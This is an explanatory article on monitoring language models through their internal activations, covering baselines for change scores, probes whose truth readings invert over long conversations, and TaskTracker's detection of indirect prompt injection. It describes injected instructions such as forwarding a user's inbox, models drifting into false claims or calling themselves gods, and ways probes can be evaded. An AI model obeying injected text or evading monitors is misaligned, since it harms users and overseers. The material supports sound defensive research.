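# Tracking Changes in a Language Model's Internal State over a Conversation

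## What is the difference between reading a model's state and measuring how it has changed?

Activation monitoring means reading a language model's internal computations while it runs, to learn things its written answer may not reveal. A model computes many numbers to produce each word, and simple tools can read some of them. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running such tools on live models, lists what earlier work had detected: whether a model "believes" a statement, whether concepts such as honesty or power-seeking are active, and whether a model carries a hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour. The software can stop an answer midway based on a reading.

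These tools usually score each point in a text on its own. But a conversation runs over many turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), and much of what a monitor should catch begins partway through. The model may take on a new persona (the character it plays, by default a helpful assistant), abandon the user's task for another, or begin to deceive. One way to catch such events is to measure how far a reading has moved from a baseline, but different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

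### Activations and the tools that read them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. The residual stream is the running vector, one per token, that every layer reads and adds to. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout a conversation, and only the context grows.

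Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the other way. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) states that in a model of this kind, the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. It depends on all of them, so the activation on the full stop that ends a tenth reply is a function of all ten turns, and even a single snapshot carries context from earlier in the conversation.

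In principle, a snapshot of a model's state contains all of the preceding context. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for essentially all settings of the weights, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token. The proof doesn't cover deliberately rounded weights. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave the same vector. In practice, far less can be read from a snapshot. Their method for recovering a prompt needs the vectors at every position, and an ordinary monitor reduces one vector to one number. Since a snapshot does in principle contain the history, the case for tracking change has to rest on how hard that history is to read.

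The usual tool for reading a model's state is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score s = w · x + c, where w is the list of weights and c is a constant. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages the score over all the tokens of a prompt and compares the result with the same threshold for every prompt. A variant keeps a running average from token to token and takes its highest value. This smooths the score but still measures how high it is, so a score that has been high from the first token can exceed the threshold just as well as one that has jumped. The work informed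 the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting group averages. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) averages a model's activations over responses that show a trait, such as insincere flattery, and subtracts the average over responses that don't. The resulting vector serves as w, and its match with a new activation gives the strength of the trait. Researchers do this subtraction once, before monitoring begins, and can then use the vector to read either states or changes.

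A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once. Each feature's strength can serve as a score, much like a probe's. Standard versions treat every token as independent of its neighbours. Lubana, Rager and colleagues criticise this assumption in *Priors in Time* (2025).

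Researchers often compare detectors by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ROC AUC measures only ranking, so it does not determine what score should trigger an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AUC of 0.998 did not show that a monitor had identified malicious content, and in which a critic with an AUC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful once its verdicts triggered interventions.

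### Four things to subtract

The level is the reading at one point in the text. The change score is the level minus a reference value, for which there are four obvious choices.

A monitor measures change by comparing the present reading with a baseline. The baseline can be the model's average value over many past conversations, its value at the previous turn, or its value early in the present conversation, such as at the first turn. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the activation after the user's request and before any outside document arrives. The monitor can also predict the present reading from the context so far and subtract the prediction, which may come from a trained network or be as crude as the mean of the earlier turns.

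In an invented conversation of five turns, a probe scores how strongly the model is playing its default assistant persona at each turn. The levels are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the usual level across conversations is 1.5. The model has switched persona at turn 4.

| Turn | Level | Minus usual value | Minus first turn | Minus previous turn | Minus mean of earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
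| 1 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a score falls below −0.9. The previous-turn score triggers it at turn 4, then returns almost to zero even though the new persona is still there. At turn 5 that score is −0.1, a smaller movement than the harmless −0.2 at turn 3. The start-of-conversation score stays displaced for as long as the persona lasts. The prediction-based score fades more slowly than the previous-turn score because the changed turns gradually enter the mean. If the level holds at 0.7, this score shrinks to −0.8 at turn 6 and about −0.67 at turn 7.

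The usual-value score never reaches −0.9 here because this conversation began well above average, so its level had to drop further to reach that score. The ranking reverses if the user's opening message installs the new persona, so that the level is 0.7 from the first turn. The start-of-conversation and previous-turn scores are then 0 at every turn, and only the usual-value score, at a steady −0.8, shows that anything is odd. But if a harmless conversation stays at 0.5 throughout because of its topic or language, the usual-value score produces a false alarm on every turn, while the other scores are correctly 0.

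A slow change is also hard to detect from the previous-turn score. If a reading falls by 1.2 evenly over twelve turns, the previous-turn score is −0.1 each time, well within the series' normal variation. The start-of-conversation score still reaches −1.2.

### Delta encoding and the need for a full copy

Data storage offers the same choice between recording values and recording changes. Delta encoding, a compression method, stores the first value and then the difference between each value and the one before it. The invented series becomes 2.0, +0.1, −0.2, −1.1, −0.1. When neighbouring values are similar, the differences are small and take less space to store.

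The starting value of 2.0 is needed to work out where the series ends. The same four differences also fit a series that starts at 5.0 and ends at 3.7, which may be a normal value. A record of turn-to-turn changes therefore can't show, on its own, whether the model finished in a normal state.

The previous-turn score resembles an incremental backup, which stores what has changed since the last backup of any kind. Restoring the data requires the last full copy and every incremental backup made after it. The start-of-conversation score is more like a differential backup, which stores everything that has changed since the last full copy, so restoring requires only that copy and the differential backup.

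An error in one link of a chain also carries into everything after it. Słowikowski and Majewski had a similar problem when they reconstructed text from activations one token at a time, using the tokens already recovered at each step. A single wrong token raised the error at every later position, and by the end of a ten-token prompt the failed reconstructions had accumulated roughly ten orders of magnitude more error than the exact ones. Storage systems limit how far errors carry by periodically saving a new full copy.

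For a monitor, the danger is narrower than the analogy suggests. If the software computes each difference from two stored levels and then adds the differences up, the middle terms cancel. The sum is the last level minus the first, so noise in the intermediate readings doesn't affect it. Errors accumulate only when each difference has an error of its own, from rounding, a skipped turn, or a rule that treats small movements as zero. For example, a rule with a cut-off of 0.15 would discard all twelve steps of the slow fall above, leaving the reconstructed level at 2.0 when the true one is 0.8. Storing the levels and computing the differences from them avoids this, and requires only one extra number per turn.

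### A change score is a level with a movable threshold

With a linear probe, subtraction has a simple algebraic meaning. Let the alarm sound when the level has fallen more than k below the reference:

s(now) − s(reference) < −k

Move the reference to the other side:

s(now) < s(reference) − k

The result is an ordinary alarm on the level, with a threshold that depends on the conversation. The probe's constant c cancels because it appears in both scores. If the first turn is the reference and k = 0.9, the invented conversation gets a threshold of 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, and a conversation that opens at 0.5 gets −0.4. If the reference is the usual value, every conversation gets 0.6, which is equivalent to using a single fixed threshold, as Kramár and colleagues do.

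Using the previous-turn score amounts to comparing the current level with a threshold that changes every turn. For turns 2 to 5, the threshold is 1.1, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.1. The switch lowers the threshold, so a level of 0.7 easily exceeds it at turn 5.

For a given linear probe, a change score uses the same information from the current activation as the level, plus one number from elsewhere. Subtracting the first turn's score shifts every later turn of a conversation by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. ROC AUC depends only on ranking, so a test that compares these turns within one conversation will find no difference between the level and the start-of-conversation score. The two can differ only when the test pools turns from many conversations.

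The equivalence fails for nonlinear probes and for monitors that measure the distance between two activations, because neither output can be split into a part that depends only on the current activation and a part that depends only on the reference. It also assumes that reading the state and measuring the change use the same weights w. A researcher who trains a new probe on differences may well get different weights, because subtraction removes properties that vary between conversations but stay constant within each one.

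### When subtraction removes noise and when it adds it

If a change score is only a level with a custom threshold, its usefulness depends on how good that threshold is, which in turn depends on two quantities.

Readings differ for two reasons even when nothing of interest is happening. First, each conversation has its own typical level, set by its topic, language or instructions. We call the variance of these levels B, for between conversations. Second, readings within a conversation scatter around its typical level, with variance W. Some of W comes from wording, and a little from the hardware. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one setting of batch size and numerical precision and tested them under others. The probes still worked well, but two to nine times as many individual classifications flipped as the comparison of overall accuracy indicated.

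Assume that the scatter is independent from one reading to the next. A level contains both sources of variation:

variance of the level = B + W

Subtracting an earlier reading from the same conversation cancels the typical level. It also brings in the earlier reading's own scatter:

variance of the difference = W + W = 2W

The difference has lower variance than a single reading only if 2W is less than B + W, that is, if B exceeds W. Using the average of n earlier readings as the reference relaxes this condition. The average has variance W/n, so the difference has variance W + W/n, and subtraction helps whenever B exceeds W/n.

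The table shows how this affects a detector's ROC AUC across many conversations. The example uses invented values, with bell-shaped noise and a switch that moves the level by 3.

| Score | Conversations differ a lot (B = 4, W = 1) | Conversations differ little (B = 0.25, W = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.829 | 0.971 |
| Minus one earlier reading | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Minus the best fraction of one earlier reading | 0.943 | 0.974 |
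| Minus the average of eight earlier readings | 0.977 | 0.977 |

Medical laboratories use the same comparison to choose between a population's normal range and a patient's own baseline. Flatland, Baral and Freeman (2020), in *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, illustrate it with 14 cats sampled over six weeks. The cats' average sodium levels ranged only from 151.5 to 155 mmol/L, so a range drawn from all the cats works well for each of them. Their average creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 mg/dL, so a cat at the low end could have its creatinine rise by half and still look normal for a cat. Veterinarians express this with an index that divides the spread between individuals by the spread within them. When the index is above 1.67, which corresponds to B at about 2.8 times W, the population range is poor at detecting changes in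 an individual. When it is below 0.7, or B at about half of W, the population range works well.

The opposite mistake is to subtract a baseline that carries little information. A World Bank blog post describes an experiment in 200 childcare centres in Malawi, where observers scored each classroom before and after a training programme. A centre's two scores had a correlation of just 0.19. That correlation is B/(B + W), so the condition "B exceeds W/n" becomes "the correlation exceeds 1/(n + 1)". The threshold is 0.5 with one baseline and 0.25 with three. The post notes that even three rounds of baseline visits would have given no more statistical power than ignoring the baseline. By the formula, it would have taken five. Subtracting the full baseline gave an estimated effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Adjusting for the baseline without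 subtracting all of it gave 0.58, which was clearly significant.

That method amounts to subtracting a fraction. Gelman (2023), in *Difference in differences*, argues for it as the general rule, with full subtraction as the special case in which the fraction equals 1. The best fraction is usually between 0 and 1. He describes an experiment in which subtracting a control measurement doubled the variance of the estimates, because the control was "essentially pure noise". In the model above, the best fraction of a single earlier reading is B/(B + W), which is 0.8 and 0.2 for the two columns of the table. Wan (2021), in *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement*, gives formulas for clinical trials that are consistent with this. With equal variances before and after, the change score is better than the raw outcome only when the correlation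 is above 0.5, and the adjusted score is at least as good as either. Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, add that this last guarantee holds for large samples. Estimating the fraction from little data loses some precision, but the loss should be slight for a monitor with thousands of logged conversations to learn from.

If the monitor never replaces its reference reading, noise in that reading shifts every later change score. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that a change score is usually negatively correlated with its own baseline, even when the two readings are unrelated. If the invented conversation had opened at 2.4 by chance, every later score measured from the start of the conversation would be 0.4 lower, and turn 3 would be at −0.5 with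 nothing wrong. Averaging several early turns reduces the problem, but it delays the start of monitoring and may include an early change in the reference.

Two assumptions in the derivation may not hold. One is that readings are independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 100 tokens account for up to about 80% of the variance of an activation, so neighbouring readings are far from independent. If the scatter in two readings has correlation r, their difference has variance 2W(1 − r). When r is above 0.5, the difference therefore varies less than a single reading, even if all conversations share one typical level. Correlation also means that averaging eight adjacent tokens reduces the scatter much less than averaging eight independent readings. Flatland and colleagues warn of a related problem in clinical testing, where limits calculated from weekly samples can be too wide for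 samples taken hours apart, so that real changes go unnoticed. A developer should estimate W at the same spacing that the monitor will use.

The other assumption is that B is a nuisance. In a clinical trial, random assignment ensures that patients' starting values are unrelated to their treatment, but nobody assigns conversations at random. A low opening level may reflect an unusual topic or a first message written to push the model out of its usual persona, and subtraction removes it in either case.

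## Why can a probe that works at the start of a conversation mislead later?

A change score subtracts an early reading from a later one, which makes sense only if the probe's weights measure the same property both times. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for "factuality", the difference between true and false answers. A direction that correctly separated true answers from false ones in an empty context could sort them backwards a few turns later.

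### Fitting a factuality direction

The main experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so the opposite answer became correct. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "no" are correct about equally often in the final set, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "yes".

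The researchers give Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activation at the answer token. This way they have activations for both answers, including the one Gemma would not have produced. They then train a logistic regression on the activations from 90% of the questions to predict whether an answer is factual, and test it on the other 10%.

The probe is trained only on generic questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A second group of questions is about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

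The researchers summarise the readings in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, a⁻ is the wrong one, and the sum is over all the questions in a set. The margin is positive when correct answers score higher overall and negative when wrong answers do.

Suppose the probe gives the correct answer to a question a score of 2 and the wrong answer a score of −1. The question adds the difference, 3, to the margin. If a long conversation lowers both scores by 4, to −2 and −5, an alarm with a fixed threshold of 0 would classify both answers as false, but the question would still add 3. A shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin, which changes sign only if wrong answers score higher in total than correct ones.

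### Opposite day

The first test was a short scripted exchange. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two example questions follow with inverted answers, one of which is that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica.

The margin on unseen science questions fell sharply after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction fitted on ethics questions also inverted. One explanation is that neither direction ever measured factuality or ethics. Training rewards models for truthful answers, so "true" and "the right thing to say here" usually coincide, and a probe fitted in an empty context can't distinguish them.

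Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by what is actually true. A regression that has to classify both versions correctly can't rely on which answer the context calls for. They used the more robust direction from this regression for their main tests on conversations.

### The replayed conversations

They then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. They added test questions at successive points in each conversation and read Gemma's activations.

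The margin on generic questions stayed about the same in both conversations. The margin on questions about the topic became negative, so the probe scored wrong answers about chakras as more factual than correct ones. Leaving the opposite-day examples out of the training data gave similar results, so training on one kind of inversion evidently didn't protect the probe against another.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

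| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The low scores on opposite day mostly show that Gemma followed the instruction. In the two longer conversations, it gave wrong answers without being asked to.

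The researchers chose which layer to read partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in these same conversations, so that choice partly explains why the generic margin was stable. But the pattern didn't depend on one layer, since it appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers.

The inversion also depended little on who had written the conversation. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible, the topic questions inverted again.

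The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, reproduced the opposite-day result. However, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, which is too close to guessing to serve as a baseline.

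Contrast-Consistent Search, which is trained without labels, did no better. It looks for a direction that gives consistent readings on a question's two answers. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance, even on generic questions.

The same problem affects steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what a model does. The researchers fitted a new direction at the token before the answer, where it predicts "yes" or "no". In an empty context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to say no. In the consciousness conversation, it made yes more likely again, so a successful test in one long context doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

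Lampinen and colleagues list several limitations. They tested few conversations and concepts, because each conversation needs its own questions. They took their main readings after the answer was in the text, so these readings don't show that the factuality direction causes the answer. The mechanism behind the inversion is unknown.

### Role-play or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, whereas a lasting change in what the model represents as true should not reverse with every message.

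They also added one turn to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the topic margin back substantially, though not above zero. Stories had a weaker effect. The margin barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. In both cases the user had asked for a story, so the fiction was explicit.

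Alternatively, the model's beliefs may have changed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) defines a belief by what a model says or does, and counts a shift when the model's answer or action differs after the context has grown. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety requests after ten rounds of debate. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side.

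These figures fit both explanations. The debaters had to take a side, which is a kind of role. The reading experiment assigned no role, so a change of belief explains it more easily, but the model could also have been continuing in the voice of the text it had read. Geng and colleagues left a fuller study of internal representations to future work.

Representations can also reorganise when the model has no character to play. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks between neighbouring words. They averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens. With enough context, these averages formed a map of the grid. They measured this by adding up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. The total reached its minimum shortly before the model became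 much better at predicting a valid next step.

When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the model learned to follow the new order. But the usual weekly order still occupied the two directions along which the activations varied most, while the new order appeared in the third and fourth. A probe fixed on the first two directions would have missed the new order.

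Later experiments disagree about how much role-play changes a model's internal state. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen historical characters, including Charles Darwin. With a system prompt describing the character, the model stayed in character on every identity question. But false claims the character would have believed, such as that an aether carries light, still scored close to other falsehoods. Role-play shifted the scores slightly toward the character's beliefs, but not nearly enough to invert them.

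Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found inversions in probe readings after a one-sentence instruction to answer as an American liberal or conservative. They trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements with no persona. When they applied the same probes to conservative positions on moral questions, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

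The disagreement may have more to do with content than with where the researchers took their readings, since the aether is a settled question and American politics is not. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of a statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read an answer in the model's own turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statement into the model's turn. Content doesn't explain the chakras result, where the wrong answers are also clearly wrong. In that case, however, the context contained a long record of the model making such claims itself, which a persona prompt doesn't provide.

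### Swapped answers or a reversed direction

Whether this is role-play or belief, a monitor's readings are ambiguous in a more basic way. Let d be the average activation of the correct answers minus the average activation of the wrong ones. For a linear probe with weights w, the average margin per question is w · d. If d becomes −d, the margin changes sign.

Either the model now represents wrong answers the way it used to represent correct ones, or it still distinguishes true from false as before but the direction that marks truth has reversed. Both descriptions give the same d, so we can't distinguish them by any calculation on these questions alone.

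Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found that a direction can nearly reverse while the model still represents the distinction it encodes. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B either to answer truthfully or to lie, and computed a factuality direction separately for each condition. The two directions were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first formed separate clusters. They began to diverge in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the later layers.

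A classifier trained in the lying condition could still separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but a late-layer probe trained on honest prompts reversed the labels. The same reversal occurred when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying. Yang and colleagues tracked the reversal across layers within a single pass, while Lampinen and colleagues compared turns of a conversation, so the two reversals may have different causes.

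The relation between two directions can also change. Kozlowski and colleagues built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis separately under each persona, then measured the cosine similarity between them, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The similarity between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. With no system prompt, the two axes were almost unrelated.

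Subtracting an earlier score doesn't solve this problem and can hide it. Suppose a monitor records the probe's score only for the answer the model gives. At the first turn, the model correctly answers "No" to a question about chakras, and the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2. Twenty turns later, the model answers "Yes" to the same question, and the two scores have swapped. The monitor records 2 both times, so the change score is 0, even though the model has gone from a true answer to a false one.

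The monitor works better if it follows one fixed claim. The score for "Yes" has risen from −2 to 2, and a developer can detect this without knowing which answer is correct. But the score would also rise this much if the model still treated chakras the same way and the meaning of the probe's direction had reversed.

The ambiguity applies equally to truth probes and the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how close a model is to its default persona. Lampinen and colleagues extend the warning to sparse autoencoders, whose features usually get one fixed interpretation.

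### Control questions

A developer can tell the two explanations apart by using questions that have known correct answers and that the conversation gives the model no reason to answer differently, such as the generic questions of Lampinen and colleagues. The monitor appends each question, with both answers, to a copy of the conversation, computes the margin and discards the copy, so the live conversation is unaffected.

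| Control questions | Topic questions | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers shift equally, margin holds | Same | The context has moved the zero point, so the threshold needs adjusting |
| Margin holds | Margin inverts | The probe still reads ordinary facts, and the model's treatment of this topic has changed |
| Margin inverts | Margin inverts | The direction tracks something other than truth in this context |
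| Margin near zero | Any result | The probe doesn't work in this context |

Opposite day belongs in the third row, and the chakras conversation in the second. The second row leaves some doubt, because a probe may combine several directions. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), some truth directions apply to every subject and others only to one. The general part of a probe could still work while a topic-specific part has reversed.

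Sturgeon and colleagues ran a check of this kind before trusting their readings. They had trained their probe on plain text but needed to use it on chat-formatted text, so they tested it on chat-formatted statements already known to be true or false. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's ROC AUC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, so readings from those layers would have been meaningless.

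If the controls fail, a developer can refit the probe on examples from later in conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports on probes that detect whether a request lacks information the model needs. Probes trained on single messages had an ROC AUC of only 0.20 to 0.55 on multi-turn conversations for three of the four models. In 74–98% of conversations, they indicated that the model had enough information one to two turns too early. Probes trained on conversation turns reached an ROC AUC of 0.925 to 0.935.

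Much of that recovery came from using position in the conversation as a shortcut. Requests tend to become complete as a conversation proceeds, so predicting from position alone scored 0.934. Among readings from the same turn number, the refitted probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, still clearly better than chance.

The refitted direction lay 57 to 81 degrees away from the single-message ones. That angle would be weak evidence on its own, because changing a prompt's wording can turn a direction by a similar amount. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) fitted directions for whether a model is under evaluation, keeping the task text identical and varying only the wording around it. Two directions fitted with the same wording on different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Between different wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.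 A developer who refits a probe late in a conversation should therefore use several wordings, and rely more on the probe's accuracy on known answers than on how far the direction has turned.

Choosing the controls is difficult too. Lampinen and colleagues counted questions such as "Are you a large language model?" as generic, but Gemma's accuracy on them fell from 90% to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god. A control can also give a false warning. When the model criticised its own replies at the end of that conversation, the margin on generic questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Asking a question may also affect the role the model is playing, and Lampinen and colleagues could not rule this out.

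Passing the controls doesn't guarantee that a probe works on every topic. Kozlowski and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary statements stayed high under both personas for all but one probe. The exception was a truth probe built on sparse autoencoder features, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. The same probes gave very different readings on controversial statements. Controls closer to the topic would be more informative, but a conversation is more likely to change how the model treats them. Contested subjects may also have no agreed answer to check against.

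## Can comparing activations before and after new text reveal a switch of task?

When a document arrives partway through a task, a monitor can compare the model's activations from before and after the model reads it. An assistant that summarises emails or answers questions from search results first reads the user's request and then some outside text. If that text contains an instruction, such as "forward this inbox to the address below", the model may carry it out. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

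Abdelnabi and colleagues built TaskTracker to detect such a switch, using the model's state before it reads the document as a baseline. They define "task drift" as any departure from the user's instructions that outside data causes. Following even a harmless instruction in the data counts, because data should never act as a command. They compare this principle to a rule in some operating systems that a region of memory may be writable or executable, but never both.

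### Two readings and a subtraction

TaskTracker wraps the input in a template that asks the model to list the requests it has received and is about to carry out. The template stops just before the list would begin, and the model never writes it. TaskTracker records the activation at the last token, first with only the user's task inside the template and then with the task and the document. Both inputs end in the same words, so any difference between the readings comes from the document:

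Δ = h(task + document) − h(task)

Here h is the activation at one layer. Abdelnabi and colleagues call Δ an activation delta and train a logistic regression to classify it as clean or poisoned.

Their dataset has more than 500,000 examples. For training, they made 418,110 clean examples, each a user task with a Wikipedia paragraph, and a poisoned copy of each with an instruction inserted at the beginning, middle or end. These instructions were harmless, such as trivia questions and translation requests. The 62,268 test examples used different kinds of attacks, including requests for code, malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). Poisoned training examples were longer than their clean copies, so a probe could have learned to detect length. The clean test examples therefore used longer documents, which would mislead a probe that relied on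 length.

The table gives the ROC AUC at five layers of each model. The last column is a separate, harder test on one of them.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 14B | Phi-3 3.8B, clean text with natural questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.577 |
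| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| 31 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

Every model scored at least 0.994 at its best layer. Llama-3 70B's score fell to 0.933 by the last of its 80 layers.

In the harder test, the poisoned texts contained the words "Now also please answer the following" and a second question about the same paragraph. The layer 7 probe scored 0.999 when the clean texts had no added question. The researchers then had GPT-4 work similar questions into the clean texts as ordinary prose, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" The layer 7 score fell to 0.577, close to guessing, so that probe had mostly been detecting the presence of a question. The layer 23 probe still scored 0.997. It apparently distinguishes questions addressed to the model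 from questions that belong to the text, though it may have relied partly on the fixed opening phrase, which appeared only in the poisoned texts.

### Learning a distance instead

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried a second detector, in which a small network E converts activations from several layers into a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained it on triplets: the state after the user's task alone, the state after a clean document, and the state after a poisoned one. The training loss for a triplet is

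max(0, ‖E(task) − E(clean)‖² − ‖E(task) − E(poisoned)‖² + 0.3)

If the squared distances from the task-only state are 0.5 for the clean state and 0.7 for the poisoned one, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the poisoned state further away. Once the poisoned state's squared distance is at least 0.3 greater than the clean state's, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. The researchers therefore searched each batch for poisoned examples that still gave a positive loss. After training, the detector raises an alarm when the distance from the task-only state exceeds a threshold.

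The best versions scored between 0.983 and 0.994, slightly below the linear probes. Scores for Llama-3 70B ranged from 0.833 to 0.987 depending on the choice of layers.

The distance is also easy to track through a text. The researchers fed documents to Mixtral 8x7B one word at a time and measured the distance after each word. In a clean document, it fluctuated at a low level. Averaged over 2,300 poisoned documents, it rose when the injected instruction began and kept growing as the instruction continued. This could help a developer find the instruction in a long document, although the detection delay, the gap between the start of the instruction and the alarm, also depends on the threshold.

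The linear probe did worse on a private set of about 13,000 examples, which included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, encoded text and subtly worded injections. Without retraining, it scored 0.934, compared with 0.728 for Prompt Guard, an open classifier from Meta that reads only the text. A proprietary classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959, and TaskTracker reached 0.989 after retraining on such data.

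Later results on robustness are mixed. Some probes have withstood attacks designed to evade them, but attackers with enough access can search for inputs that make activations look harmless. *Latent Undertow* reports that ordinary typos weaken injection probes that read a single position.

### What the subtraction contributes

A high score for Δ doesn't show that subtracting helped, because the same classifier trained on h(task + document) alone might score just as high. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't report this comparison in the main text or the appendices. They did test whether the template mattered, and on Mistral 7B a linear probe worked about as well without it, scoring 0.999 at layer 15.

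Their training data suggests that the benefit of subtraction could be small. A clean example and its poisoned copy have the same user task, so they have the same reference:

[h(poisoned) − h(task)] − [h(clean) − h(task)] = h(poisoned) − h(clean)

Subtracting the reference doesn't change the difference within a pair. It can only help by making examples with different user tasks more alike, which is worthwhile when those tasks add more variation than the reference does. The retrained result on the private data is even weaker evidence, because the researchers paired the documents with a generic task such as summarisation. If every document had the same task, the reference was always the same vector, and subtracting a constant can't improve a linear classifier.

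Probes that read only the current activation, without subtracting an earlier one, also score highly. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The probe read one activation just before each reply and predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injection. It scored 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. The paper reports strong results with several ways of representing the activations, but its main experiments don't isolate the effect of subtracting earlier activations.

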